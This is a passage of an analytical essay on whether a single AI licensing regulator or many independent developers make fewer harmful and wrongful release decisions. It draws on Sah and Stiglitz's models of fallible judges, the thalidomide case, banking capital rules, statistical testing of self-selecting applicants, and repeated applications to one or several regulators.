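Sah does not claim that centralised and decentralised societies perform equally well on average in practice. A society that depends on a few people has more reason to choose them carefully, as the Chinese imperial bureaucracy did with its examinations. The same could apply to a regulator. If better recruitment lowered its noise from 1 to 0.8, the expected number of bad releases would fall from 0.23 to 0.06, a larger gain than any from rearranging the errors. But Sah doubts that careful selection solves the problem, because candidates learn to pass the examination through coaching, and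 the abilities a society needs change faster than the way it selects people. An AI agency that recruited experts in testing chatbots could need people who understand automated laboratories a few years later.

Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found some evidence for the wider swings when they tested Sah's conjecture on countries' growth rates. Growth varied more under centralised rule, between countries and within the same country over time, and autocracies were more likely to be among both the best and the worst performers. But dictatorships and democracies differ in far more than their number of decision-makers, so we can infer little from these findings about how much a single regulator's results would vary.

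Sah also makes an argument about thresholds that seems to count against a single AI regulator. Suppose an economy's prospects collapse once its capital falls below a certain level, as can happen when a country loses its credit rating and can no longer afford to borrow. A centralised society is more likely to fall below that level because it has a higher chance of a very bad result. For example, one bad dictator can do enough damage in a few years to hold a country back for many years afterwards.

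The argument works because Sah adds up everyone's performance. Suppose that losing half its wealth ruins a society, and that each manager has an independent 2.3 per cent chance of losing everything in their care. If one manager holds all the wealth, the chance of ruin is 2.3 per cent. If ten managers each hold a tenth, at least five would have to fail to ruin the society, and the chance of that is about one in 700,000.

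If any manager's mistake could wipe out the whole society's wealth instead of a tenth of it, dividing the authority among ten managers would make ruin nine times as likely, just as ten developers with one shared capability err nine times as often as a single judge. A developer whose model could cause a worldwide catastrophe is in the same position as these managers. The good results of the other nine developers would not offset the harm, because it would not be limited to one developer's share. Sah's threshold argument still applies to AI systems whose damage stays mostly with their own users, such as software for screening loan applications.

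### Thalidomide under different national rules

National drug regulators divide authority much as Sah's managers do, because each regulator's mistakes fall mainly on its own population. The best-known example is thalidomide, a sedative that Chemie Grünenthal introduced in West Germany in 1957 and that pregnant women took for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, and that it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* gives a figure of about 5,000 for West Germany.

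Thalidomide harmed few American families; WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts only 17 cases in the United States. The company's American partner applied to the FDA in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge of the application, refused to approve it because the evidence was inadequate, despite what the FDA describes as constant pressure from the company. Vargesson writes that reports of nerve damage in patients and the possible effects in pregnancy worried her. East Germany also refused to approve the drug. In 1961 two doctors, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, independently confirmed that it was causing the birth defects.

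If one authority had decided for the whole world, either Kelsey's caution would have protected every country or every country would have sold the drug. Over many such decisions, the average harm might still have been the same as when each country decided for itself.

The case is weaker evidence for having several regulators than it first appears. West Germany had no effective drug laws or oversight at the time, so the case partly compares having a regulator with hardly having one. It is also a selected example, famous because Kelsey was right. Sah warns of a similar mistake in the study of dictatorships, where admirers of centralised rule point to Singapore and South Korea even though most developing countries of the period had centralised governments and did poorly. A fair test of drug regulators would include the useful medicines they refused or delayed, and other dangerous ones they let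 through.

Thalidomide is also an example of persistent error. Laboratories traditionally screened drugs on mice, which turned out to be less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits and primates. National regulators that all relied on mouse tests would have tended to miss the same danger, so the decisions of 46 countries were far from 46 independent judgments.

### Rules that change what firms build

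Besides judging finished models, the regulator can influence what developers build through its rules, which may make their models more alike. *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (Romano, 2019) describes how this happened in banking. Since 1988, international standards called the Basel Accords have set how much capital banks should hold against each kind of asset. Capital is mainly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank needed $80 of capital for a $1,000 loan to a business, $40 for a $1,000 mortgage, and only $16 for $1,000 of highly rated securities backed by mortgages.

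The $40 that supported one $1,000 mortgage could therefore support $2,500 of mortgage securities. Banks responded by holding more of these securities, on average, than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds did, both in amount and as a share of their holdings. The low requirement for mortgages had been reasonable in the 1980s, when most mortgages went to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s many of the securities contained loans to people with poor credit, yet they received the same high ratings. By the time American house prices fell, banks in many countries had made the same bet. Romano argues that uniform rules helped turn a largely American problem into a global one.

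Romano accepts that banks also copy one another without encouragement from regulators. A manager whose bank fails alongside the others is less likely to be blamed, and a government is more likely to rescue many banks than one. She also notes that some uniform rules would not have pushed banks toward the same assets. A simple limit on total borrowing, for example, does not make one kind of asset more attractive than another.

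An AI licence could create the same problem if it depended on one published test. Developers would train their models to pass the test and adopt the safeguards that scored well on it. Ten models that might have had different weaknesses would then tend to share one, and an attack that defeated one model's safeguards might defeat all ten. This could happen even if the regulator had little persistent error of its own. A rule closer to the borrowing limit would state how much harm a model may enable and leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. That could reduce the pressure towards similar models but not remove it, because the regulator would still need some way to measure the harm.

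Financial regulators already face a dilemma because spreading investments makes each bank less likely to fail, but makes banks more likely to fail together if many spread their investments in the same way. In the model systems studied in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), the banks' exposure to risk and the diversity of their investments largely explain the expected cost of multiple failures. This suggests that regulators could make the system safer by rewarding diversity as well as individual soundness. An AI regulator that approved each model on its own merits would have no reason to notice that all the models relied on the same safeguard.

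### Many firms with one evaluator

Shared judgment can also lower average quality. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

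When two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, using a shared algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, and yet the two may hire worse people on average than if both had used their own evaluators. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the list the first firm used, so any error in the list affects both. If the second firm uses its own evaluator, it evaluates the remaining candidates independently, which can improve its choice more than the algorithm's extra accuracy would. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee hiring two people, which may do better to meet again and draw up a new ranking for the second post than to take the runner-up from the first.

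The loss can be small. In one example with three candidates, the people hired were worth about 4 per cent less when both firms used the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, average quality fell only from about 0.552 to 0.551. The result also depends on the kind of error. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing the algorithm makes no difference, and in one example with 15 candidates, sharing is better than using an equally accurate independent evaluator. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

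In licensing, unlike hiring, approving one model doesn't take a place from another, so shared error leaves the average number of mistakes at 0.23. The hiring result would apply if an authority ranked models and admitted only a few, such as three for use in public hospitals. It could then do better by running fresh evaluations to choose the second and third. Kleinberg and Raghavan also point out that this kind of loss can continue unnoticed because it causes no sudden failure.

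### Learning from mistakes that society survives

A bad release can reveal a persistent error if society survives it. Suppose the regulator approves one model with h = 2 and discovers the harm before it rules on a second, equally harmful model. If its errors are entirely case-by-case, the second model still has a 2.3 per cent chance of approval. If half of the error variance is persistent, the chance is 17.8 per cent, because the first mistake is evidence that the regulator's methods are too lenient. If all of it is persistent, the regulator will certainly approve the second model unless it changes its methods. A regulator that has made one harmful approval therefore has good reason to recheck its other recent approvals.

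Persistent error has an advantage over case-by-case error because it comes from a common flaw, and correcting that flaw can prevent many later mistakes. If the ten models arrive one at a time and the regulator fixes the flaw after the first disaster, a fully persistent error causes one bad release instead of ten. The expected number of bad releases falls from 0.23 to 0.023.

But the correction has to come quickly. Thalidomide was on sale for about four years before doctors confirmed that it caused birth defects. A regulator that took that long to recognise a flaw in its tests could approve many AI models in the meantime.

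When judges decide differently, the flaw can be easier to find. If one country permits a product and a similar country does not, an injury that becomes common only in the first is a strong clue that the product caused it. A single worldwide judge removes that comparison. A wrong refusal is especially hard to discover when nobody anywhere has used the product. In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, Romano proposes a way to keep some of this information in banking. Countries could depart from the Basel rules if a peer review approved the change. Reviewers would then monitor the results and withdraw permission for any departure that increased the risk to the global system.

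Thalidomide led to lasting improvements of this kind. According to *The History of Thalidomide* (2002), the disaster brought about Britain's Committee on the Safety of Drugs and a stronger FDA. Vargesson adds that drug screening came to include several animal species. But much of this knowledge came from injuries to children in countries that had sold the drug, and the United States learned from it with far fewer injuries of its own. Leaving countries free to make different decisions amounts to an experiment on their populations, even if unplanned.

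Nobody could learn from an error that destroyed civilisation, because nobody would be left to compare the results or repair the test. A record without disasters doesn't prove much either. A regulator with s = 1 and fully persistent error would get through all ten harmful models without a bad release 97.7 per cent of the time, and one with twice the noise would do so 84.1 per cent of the time. That difference is too small for a clean record to show which of the two a country has.

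For fatal harms, a regulator therefore has to look for persistent error before it approves anything. It could give its reviewers test models with known dangers deliberately hidden in them and see which ones they miss. It could also assess the same model with different methods. Suppose it has two methods, each with s = 1 and fully persistent error, and their errors are unrelated. If it uses one method for five of the ten harmful models and the other for the rest, the chance of at least one bad release is 4.5 per cent, about twice as high as with a single method. If it uses both methods on every model and averages the results, the chance falls to 0.23 per cent. Averaging doubles the number of assessments, but it also lowers the chance of wrongly blocking a model with a true value of +1 from 15.9 to 7.9 per cent.

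## How repeated applications and rival jurisdictions restore the selection effect

The analysis so far has assumed that a refusal is final. In practice, a developer can usually apply again, and if new reviewers assess the model from scratch, they may mistakenly approve it. For a harmful model with h = 2 and an unbiased regulator with s = 1, a single application has a 2.3 per cent chance of approval. With five applications, the chance of at least one approval is 10.9 per cent, the same as the chance that at least one of five independent developers would release the model. With 31 applications, it exceeds 50 per cent.

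If the regulator instead waits for all five reviews and averages them, the chance of approval is about four in a million. With repeated applications, one error above 2 is enough to release the model, even after four correct refusals. With averaging, the model is released only if the five errors add up to more than 10, which is very unlikely when they are independent.

Averaging works this well only if the regulator waits for all five reviews before deciding. If it instead approves as soon as the running average is favourable, the model still has a 2.3 per cent chance of approval after the first review, which would cancel the later reviews that would have exposed the mistake. Over up to five reviews the chance is 2.4 per cent, about 6,000 times as high as when the regulator waits. However, a running average makes retries nearly useless at h = 2. If four reviews have averaged −2, the fifth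 would have to score above +8 to make the average favourable.

Review gives less protection against harms that are hard to see. At h = 0.1, a single review wrongly approves 46 per cent of the time, and unlimited retries against a running average raise this to 87 per cent. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) studies rules that remain safe even if the applicant chooses when to stop collecting evidence. Such a rule keeps a score that starts at 1. If the product is bad, the score does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*.

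The regulator could multiply a model's score by e^(2x − 2) after each review, where x is the reviewer's estimate of the model's value. If approval requires a score of 100, a harmful model has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever passing, however many times its developer reapplies. A model with a true value of +2 would need about three reviews on average to pass.

The results above assume that errors are independent across reviews. If half of the error variance instead persists from one review to the next, at least one of five separate attempts at h = 2 succeeds 8.4 per cent of the time, somewhat less often than with independent errors. However, the average of five reviews fails 0.5 per cent of the time, up from four times in a million.

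### Which products companies submit

A regulator sees only the products that companies choose to submit, and its own rules influence that choice. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, considers a company that knows its product is bad but could pay for a trial and hope for a lucky result. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of approval exceeds the cost of the trial divided by the benefit of approval. A regulator that keeps the chance below this ratio deters all such companies. Tetenov thinks deterrence is important because good ideas are scarce and there may be an almost unlimited supply of bad ones. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts the ratio at about 15 per cent for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes a drug's approval.

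Self-selection also helps to explain why regulators demand strong evidence. If both errors mattered equally and applicants were a random sample, a regulator could accept whatever the evidence favoured, even slightly. A product with no effect would then pass half the time. The unbiased regulator in the model likewise approves an AI system with a true value of zero half the time. Tetenov reports that, to justify the conventional 5 per cent test by the importance of the errors alone, a regulator would have to weight losses from wrongful approval 102 times as heavily as losses from wrongful refusal.

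*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with a trial that costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5 per cent of useless drugs and 80 per cent of effective ones. If approval brings $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it does not run it. If approval brings $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, the same test would then produce a pool of approved drugs of which 56 per cent are useless.

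At h = 2, a developer that knows its model is harmful but cares only about profit will apply if approval is worth more than 44 times the cost of applying. If each review starts fresh, a second application has the same cost and the same chance of success, so it is worthwhile whenever the first was. If retries are unlimited and approval keeps its value, the developer either never submits the model or keeps applying until a regulator approves it.

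Applying for approval may cost AI developers little compared with the reward, because they have already paid for training. If approval is worth 1,000 times the cost of an application, the regulator must keep a harmful model's chance of approval below 0.1 per cent to deter its developer from applying. For the harms that are hardest to detect, this requires an approval threshold about 3.1 standard deviations above zero.

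Bates and colleagues also compare simplified versions of the FDA's rules. If a company must succeed in two independent trials, a placebo has a 0.0625 per cent chance of approval. If success in either trial is enough, the chance is 4.94 per cent, 79 times as high. If the trials cost $50 million in total and approval brings a profit of $10 billion, a company that submits a placebo loses $44 million on average under the strict rule and gains $444 million under the loose one. The loose rule is an extreme case, but the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which discourage such attempts.

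Applicants with bad products also prefer less precise tests. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model companies that choose the size of their own trials. They find that companies whose product is worse than the existing one choose the smallest trial allowed, which costs less and leaves more to chance. The developer of a harmful AI model likewise gains from a noisy review, so the regulator should set the minimum amount of testing itself. The paper also shows that a looser approval threshold attracts less effective products, while a stricter one may keep worthwhile products from being submitted.

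### When a costly application earns too much trust

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) describes how making applications more expensive can raise the rate of wrongful approvals, even though it might seem an obvious way to discourage weak applications. In the paper's model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, though neither is certain of the product's quality. The firm can run up to two public experiments, then submit the product or give up.

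The regulator cannot always tell a product slightly below its standard from one that meets it, so in doubtful cases it rejects enough submissions to make weak firms indifferent between applying and staying out. A higher submission cost helps deter these firms, which lets the regulator accept a larger share of doubtful submissions. Some of the products it accepts are still below standard, so the chance that a given submission is wrongly approved rises.

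Tetenov reaches a different conclusion because the regulator in his model commits to a threshold, whereas the one in Carpenter and Ting's becomes more trusting when applying is expensive. A high fee for an AI licence would therefore be a safer deterrent if officials did not treat a developer's willingness to pay as evidence that its model is safe.

Carpenter and Ting tested their predictions on American drug approvals. Nobody can observe wrongful approvals directly, so they used indirect signs, such as serious changes to a drug's label or its withdrawal from another rich country. A 1992 law introduced fees that paid for more reviewers, and approval times fell. Carpenter and Ting treat the faster review as a fall in the total burden of submission, and found that it was associated with fewer apparent errors. But the result was statistically significant for only one of their two international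 measures, the absence of a drug from at least five rich countries, and companies may have chosen not to sell there. Better technology for detecting hazards could also explain the improvement.

Among large firms' drugs that took a long time to develop, those from more experienced firms had fewer apparent errors, as the model predicts. For short development times, the model predicts the opposite, and the evidence was mixed. A regulator therefore cannot assume that large, established applicants are always safer.

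### Developers that stop checking

Some proposals use the applicant's choices as evidence. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) draws conclusions from a company's decision to run a trial, and recommends the same limit as Tetenov (the cost of the trial divided by the profit from success). *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proposes offering tests at different costs, so that the applicant's choice of test reveals some of its private beliefs.

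These methods depend on applicants knowing something useful about their products that the regulator does not. Bates and colleagues assume that a company knows whether its drug works, but acknowledge that companies seldom do. A developer that relies on the regulator to find problems may know even less, because it has done less checking. If it thinks its model has an even chance of being good, it may expect approval about half the time, and so apply whenever approval is worth more than about twice the cost of applying. A threshold that deters developers who know their model is harmful therefore does little to deter developers that have not checked theirs.

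Suppose ten developers have the same dangerous capability at h = 2, and the regulator judges each application afresh. If each developer first makes its own independent judgment, the chance of at least one release is 0.5 per cent. If all ten apply without checking first, the chance is 20.6 per cent, the same as for ten careful developers with no regulator, because each application is still judged only once. If each developer may apply five times, again without checking, the chance is 68 per cent.

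To keep its advantage, the regulator has to make one decision for all ten applications. It also needs developers to keep checking. Making them liable for harm even after approval would give them a reason to, although a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets.

### Approval through a missed deadline

Default approval after a missed deadline, which the American AI Security Act would allow, adds a second route to release. If the government misses the deadline with probability m and otherwise approves a harmful model with probability p, the total chance of release is:

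m + (1 − m) · p

With m = 5 per cent and h = 2, a single application has a 7.2 per cent chance of approval, about three times the chance from the review alone. With five applications, the chance that at least one is approved rises to 31 per cent. At h = 4, where a completed review would almost never approve the model, the chance over five applications is still 22.6 per cent.

Repeated applications also make missed deadlines more likely, since each one takes up reviewers' time. If an office can complete ten reviews in a period and receives twelve applications, two of them, or 17 per cent, pass by default. The bill would require a new review after a substantial modification, so a developer could restart the review period by substantially changing its model. The government could not easily send the excess work elsewhere. Representative Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November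 that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk.

Default approval prevents an agency from blocking a model indefinitely by doing nothing. A law could instead treat a missed deadline as a refusal and let the developer ask a court to order a decision. This would close the second route, but the agency's delays would hurt developers.

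### One approval that opens every market

A developer can also retry by applying in another country. If approval by any one of three independent regulators gives the whole world access, a harmful model with h = 2 is released 6.7 per cent of the time, because release depends on the most favourable of three judgments, as it does with three developers. If the regulators use similar methods and half of their error variance is shared by all three, the figure is 5.7 per cent.

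Differences in leniency make this worse. Suppose two of the regulators are unbiased and the third is lenient by 1. The third alone would approve the model 15.9 per cent of the time, and at least one of the three would approve it 19.6 per cent of the time. Even if the two unbiased regulators became perfect, the total would fall only to 15.9 per cent. Improving the strict regulators therefore achieves little while every applicant can still apply to a lenient one.

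This applies most fully to models with downloadable weights, because people everywhere can copy the weights once one country permits publication. Online services are easier to confine, since a provider can refuse customers in countries that have not approved the model. But a user in a country that has approved it could still design a pathogen or attack foreign computers, so other countries would not protect their populations by refusing to admit the service.

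A country's refusal to license a product still protects its people when the harm stays where the product is used. The American refusal to approve thalidomide spared most families there because the drug could injure them only if it reached patients in the country. An AI system that assesses job applications or advises doctors is similar, if the country can keep it out of local offices and hospitals.

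A refusal in the developer's home country can also protect people abroad. The American order of June 2026, for example, led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. If a government can stop its own companies from releasing a model anywhere, those companies cannot gain by applying elsewhere unless they move. But the government has no such power over a foreign developer with the same capability.

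### Remedies and what they cost

The table compares several rules for repeated applications to one regulator, assuming that s = 1, errors are independent, and the developer reapplies after each refusal for as long as the rule allows, up to five reviews.

| Rule | Harmful model (h = 2) approved | Useful model (true value +1) approved |
|---|---|---|
| One application only | 2.3% | 84.1% |
| Five fresh reviews, any approval is enough | 10.9% | over 99.9% |
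| At most two fresh reviews | 4.5% | 97.5% |
| Up to five reviews with a rising bar | 4.3% | 99.8% |
| Up to five reviews, decided on the running average | 2.4% | 99.6% |
| Average taken after all five reviews | 0.0004% | 98.7% |

Keeping a record of past refusals makes it possible to use the running average. For a model that has not changed, using the average is almost as safe as allowing only one application, and it blocks far fewer useful models. The record should include applications that developers withdrew when a refusal looked likely. Otherwise, developers could erase bad results by withdrawing in time.

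The record can count against a model even after its developer has repaired it. Suppose the first review scored a harmful model at −2, and the developer then raised its true value to +1. A fresh review would approve the repaired model 84.1 per cent of the time, but if the regulator averages the new review with the old one, the chance falls to 15.9 per cent. The regulator therefore has to judge how much of the old evidence still applies, and developers will have a reason to exaggerate their repairs. Reviewers who know about earlier refusals may also follow them instead of forming their own view, so it would be better to show them the record only after they have submitted their estimates.

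A limit on retries is simple and saves reviewers' time, but it treats a repaired model the same as an unchanged one. It also requires a definition of when two models are the same. If a new name or a little extra training resets the count, the limit has no effect. A broad definition could permanently exclude a model whose faults the developer has fixed.

The rising bar in the table starts at zero and increases to 0.28, 0.53, 0.77 and 0.98 on later attempts, halving the harmful model's chance of approval each time. Even with unlimited attempts, its total chance of approval would stay at about 4.5 per cent. The rising bar also makes it harder for useful models that were unlucky at first to pass. A model with a true value of +1 has only about an even chance on its fifth attempt.

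How steeply the bar should rise may depend on what a retry costs the applicant. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, consider companies that test several treatments or groups of patients in one study. If the study costs the same however many tests it contains, the bar for each test should rise with their number, because each extra test adds a chance of a lucky result at no extra cost. If costs rise in proportion to the number of tests, no adjustment is necessary. Using published data on the cost of drug trials, Viviano and colleagues calculate that a 5 per cent significance level for one test should become 3.2 per cent for two and 2.6 per cent for three.

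By analogy, the bar for approval should rise more steeply for a developer that resubmits an old file than for one that pays for a full set of new tests. The analogy is limited, because charging for each retry removes the applicant's unfair advantage but still exposes the public to another chance of a mistaken approval. If the harm would be catastrophic, the bar should rise with each retry even when retries are expensive.

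Regulators in different countries could recognise one another's refusals. A developer that failed in one country could not try the other two, and the chance of releasing the harmful model would fall from 6.7 per cent back to 2.3 per cent. But a developer could still apply first to the most lenient regulator, and if that regulator approved, there would be no refusal for the others to recognise. A single mistaken or politically motivated refusal would also keep a useful model out of every market.

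Requiring all three countries to approve would remove the advantage of choosing where to apply. A harmful model would pass about once in 85,000 times, but a useful one with a true value of +1 would pass only 60 per cent of the time. If two approvals were enough, the harmful model would pass 0.15 per cent of the time and the useful one 93 per cent, so both errors would be rarer than with a single regulator. Each government would then have to accept being outvoted on a model it considered dangerous and share evidence about dangerous capabilities with countries it may not trust.

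## What wrongly blocked releases do to the comparison

Requiring three regulators to agree almost eliminates harmful approvals, but it also blocks many useful models. The comparison so far has mostly been of catastrophic release errors. Whether one regulator still does better than independent developers once blocked models are included depends on how many useful models it blocks and how valuable they are.

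### One approval or several

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, a 1985 paper by Sah and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, examines this trade-off by comparing two ways of arranging two fallible judges. In a polyarchy, either judge can accept a project, and a project that one rejects goes to the other. In a hierarchy, both judges have to accept it. If each judge accepts a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p), and the hierarchy with probability p².

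A single regulator accepts the project with probability p, which is halfway between the acceptance probabilities of the polyarchy and the hierarchy. At p = 0.5, for example, the polyarchy accepts 75 per cent of projects, the single regulator 50 per cent and the hierarchy 25 per cent. Because this holds for both good and bad projects, the single regulator's expected value is also halfway between the other two. If reviews cost nothing, a single regulator can therefore never do better than both the polyarchy and the hierarchy.

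To see which arrangement is best, Sah and Stiglitz imagine that both judges review every project. Everyone should accept the projects that both judges like and reject those that both dislike, so only the split decisions matter. The polyarchy accepts these and the hierarchy rejects them. The polyarchy is therefore better when

α · x₁ · p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) · x₂ · p₂(1 − p₂)

Here α is the share of projects that are good, x₁ is the gain from a good project, x₂ is the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ are a judge's chances of accepting a good project and a bad one. If bad projects are common or cause very large losses, a split decision is a reason to refuse the project.

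With more judges, a rule can fall between requiring one approval and requiring all of them. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies committees that accept a project if at least k of n members approve. A simple majority is best if judges are equally likely to make either error and the expected gains and losses are equal. Suppose five independent judges each assess a model whose true value is either −2 or +2, so that each is right 97.7 per cent of the time. If the expected harm is larger than the expected benefit, a majority remains the best rule until the harm is 43 times as large. Requiring four approvals is best when the harm is between 43 and about 79,000 times as large, and requiring all five is best beyond that.

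Judges can also work in groups. In one arrangement, a project needs the approval of every judge in at least one group. Sah and Stiglitz loosely compare this to a market economy. With enough layers of this kind, the errors become as rare as one likes, and only the cost of reviewing prevents perfect decisions. For AI, this could mean that each developer may release a model only if its own independent reviewer also approves.

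### A test on mutual funds

These predictions follow from simple probability, but real organisations also have office politics, dominant personalities and members who copy one another. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) reports the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's 1986 version of the model. It covers 609 American mutual funds and 153,457 decisions to buy a stock between late 2004 and early 2007. Funds report their holdings every quarter, so a researcher can see both what they bought and what they passed over.

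Csaszar sorted the funds into three groups using descriptions by Morningstar, an investment research firm. One manager made the decisions at 324 funds, several managers had to agree at 233, and each of several managers could buy independently at 52. A bad purchase was a stock that did worse in the next quarter than the average stock the fund might have bought, and a missed opportunity was a stock the fund did not buy that did at least as well as that average. To make funds comparable, Csaszar measured each one's errors against those of 100,000 portfolios drawn at random from the same stocks.

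The results matched the model. Funds whose managers could act alone bought 30 to 50 per cent more stocks than funds whose managers had to agree. They did about 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations worse at avoiding bad purchases, and better by a similar amount at avoiding missed opportunities. Funds with a single manager fell between the two on both errors, as the formula predicts, but their difference from the funds that required agreement was too small to rule out chance.

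A fund's structure changed which errors it made but not the total of the two, which was about the same in all three groups and no different from what picking stocks at random would produce. The effect was also small, explaining less than 1 per cent of the variation in either error. In some of the funds whose managers acted alone, the managers had divided the portfolio among themselves, which is different from giving a rejected stock a second chance. Where Morningstar did not say how managers worked together, Csaszar assumed that they had to agree.

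A fund loses as much by missing a dollar of profit as by losing a dollar, so it has little reason to prefer one error to the other. Csaszar recommends requiring agreement where bad acceptances do more damage than missed opportunities, as they would with potentially catastrophic AI models.

### One harmful model and one useful model

Suppose ten developers share a capability whose true value is either −2 or +2, and either they or a regulator must decide whether to release it. All judges have s = 1 and independent errors, and at least one developer always applies to the regulator.

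| Arrangement | Harmful model released | Useful model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers, any of whom may release | 20.6% | practically never |
| One unbiased regulator | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One regulator, strict by 1 | 0.13% | 15.9% |
| Ten developers, each requiring an estimate above 1 | 1.3% | practically never |
| Five developers, each needing an independent reviewer's approval | 0.26% | practically never |

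Replacing the ten developers in the first row with an unbiased regulator prevents the release of 18.3 per cent of harmful models, but also blocks 2.3 per cent of useful ones. The expected benefit is the share of models that are useful multiplied by the gain from releasing one, and the expected harm is the share that are harmful multiplied by the loss from releasing one. The unbiased regulator does better unless the expected benefit is more than about eight times the expected harm.

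If one model in a hundred is harmful, and a harmful release does as much harm as a useful one does good, the expected benefit is 99 times the expected harm, and the developers do better. If a harmful release instead does 100 times as much harm as a useful one does good, the expected harm and benefit are almost equal, and the regulator does better. The case for a regulator therefore depends on how common harmful models are and how much damage they do.

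Strictness removes much of this margin. A regulator that is strict by 1, perhaps because officials fear blame for approvals, does better than the ten developers only if the expected harm is more than about 0.78 times the expected benefit. It does better than an unbiased regulator only if the expected harm is more than 6.4 times the expected benefit.

The ten developers who each require an estimate above 1 do better than the unbiased regulator on both errors. A useful model gets ten chances to pass, so each developer can demand strong evidence with little risk that all ten will reject it. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, likewise found that judges in a polyarchy should use stricter cut-offs than those in a hierarchy. In one of their examples, where good projects are in the minority and judges' errors have a maximum size, the polyarchy can set a cut-off high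 enough to exclude every bad project, and it earns more than the hierarchy. Errors that follow a bell curve have no maximum size, so no cut-off could exclude every harmful AI model.

Each firm in a polyarchy may still choose the wrong cut-off for society, because it considers only its own profit and not how its choices affect the other firm. Sah and Stiglitz call this a selection externality. They add in their 1985 paper that the case for a hierarchy may be stronger when one organisation's decisions affect others. A catastrophic release is an extreme example of such an effect.

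The choice of arrangement also affects which projects people create. In the 1984 model, inventors gain more when someone accepts their project, so they try to invent kinds that are likely to pass. In the example, a useful AI model is about five times as likely as a harmful one to reach the public when any of the ten developers may release it, and 43 times as likely under the unbiased regulator. The ratio exceeds 600 under the strict regulator, but that regulator also blocks about one useful model in six, which could discourage people from building useful models at all.

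### A full range of models

Real models vary widely in value, so suppose their true values follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the same as that of one developer's random error. Bostrom and colleagues made these assumptions when they calculated how far each developer should raise its threshold. Releasing every model and releasing none both have an expected value of zero.

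| Arrangement | Expected value per model | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.399 | 100% |
| One unbiased regulator, s = 1 | 0.282 | 71% |
| Five developers, uncorrected | 0.211 | 53% |
| Ten developers, uncorrected | 0.144 | 36% |
| Four developers with a threshold of 1 | 0.327 | 82% |
| Ten developers with a threshold of 1.5 | 0.345 | 86% |
| One regulator averaging four estimates | 0.357 | 89% |

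Uncorrected developers release N/(N + 1) of all models on average, so ten of them release 91 per cent even though only half are worth releasing. They obtain almost the whole possible benefit of 0.399 but cause harm of 0.255. The unbiased regulator forgoes a benefit of 0.058 and causes the same amount of harm. It does better than the ten developers unless a unit of benefit matters more than 3.4 times as much as a unit of harm.

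A regulator can be considerably worse than one developer and still match the ten developers. If it is unbiased, its expected value is 0.399/√(1 + s²), which matches theirs when s is about 2.6. With s = 1 and a bias of b, its expected value is 0.282 · e^(−b²/4), which matches theirs when b is about 1.6 in either direction. If that bias is towards refusal, the regulator approves only about 12 per cent of models. A regulator that refuses everything has an expected value of zero, which is worse than even the ten uncorrected developers achieve.

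A system in which any of ten authorities can veto a release would have the same low expected value, 0.144, as one in which any of ten developers can release a model. Only 9 per cent of models would pass, because the most pessimistic authority decides. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse in reverse, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Adding separate agencies with a veto over AI releases would therefore make catastrophic errors rarer but could destroy most of the value of useful models.

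Four developers who all use the corrected threshold do better than an equally noisy regulator, because together they have four independent estimates. If the regulator averages those four estimates, it again does better than the developers. The choice between one regulator and several developers therefore depends largely on which makes better use of the available information.

The developers do better than the single regulator only if at least nine of the ten use the corrected threshold of 1.5. If all ten use it, the expected value is 0.345. If one keeps a threshold of zero, the value falls to 0.312, and if two do, it falls to 0.279, slightly below the regulator's 0.282. In the box experiments of Lewis and colleagues, people hardly became more cautious as their group grew, which suggests that two of ten companies could easily fail to correct their thresholds.

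### Rare catastrophes

The calculation gives extreme harm very little weight because a bell curve contains few extreme values. Models with true values below −3 account for only 1.1 per cent of all potential harm, and those below −4 for about 0.03 per cent. The regulator's noise limit of 2.6 therefore mostly reflects its performance on ordinary models. The limit was only 1.36 for catastrophic release errors at h = 3.

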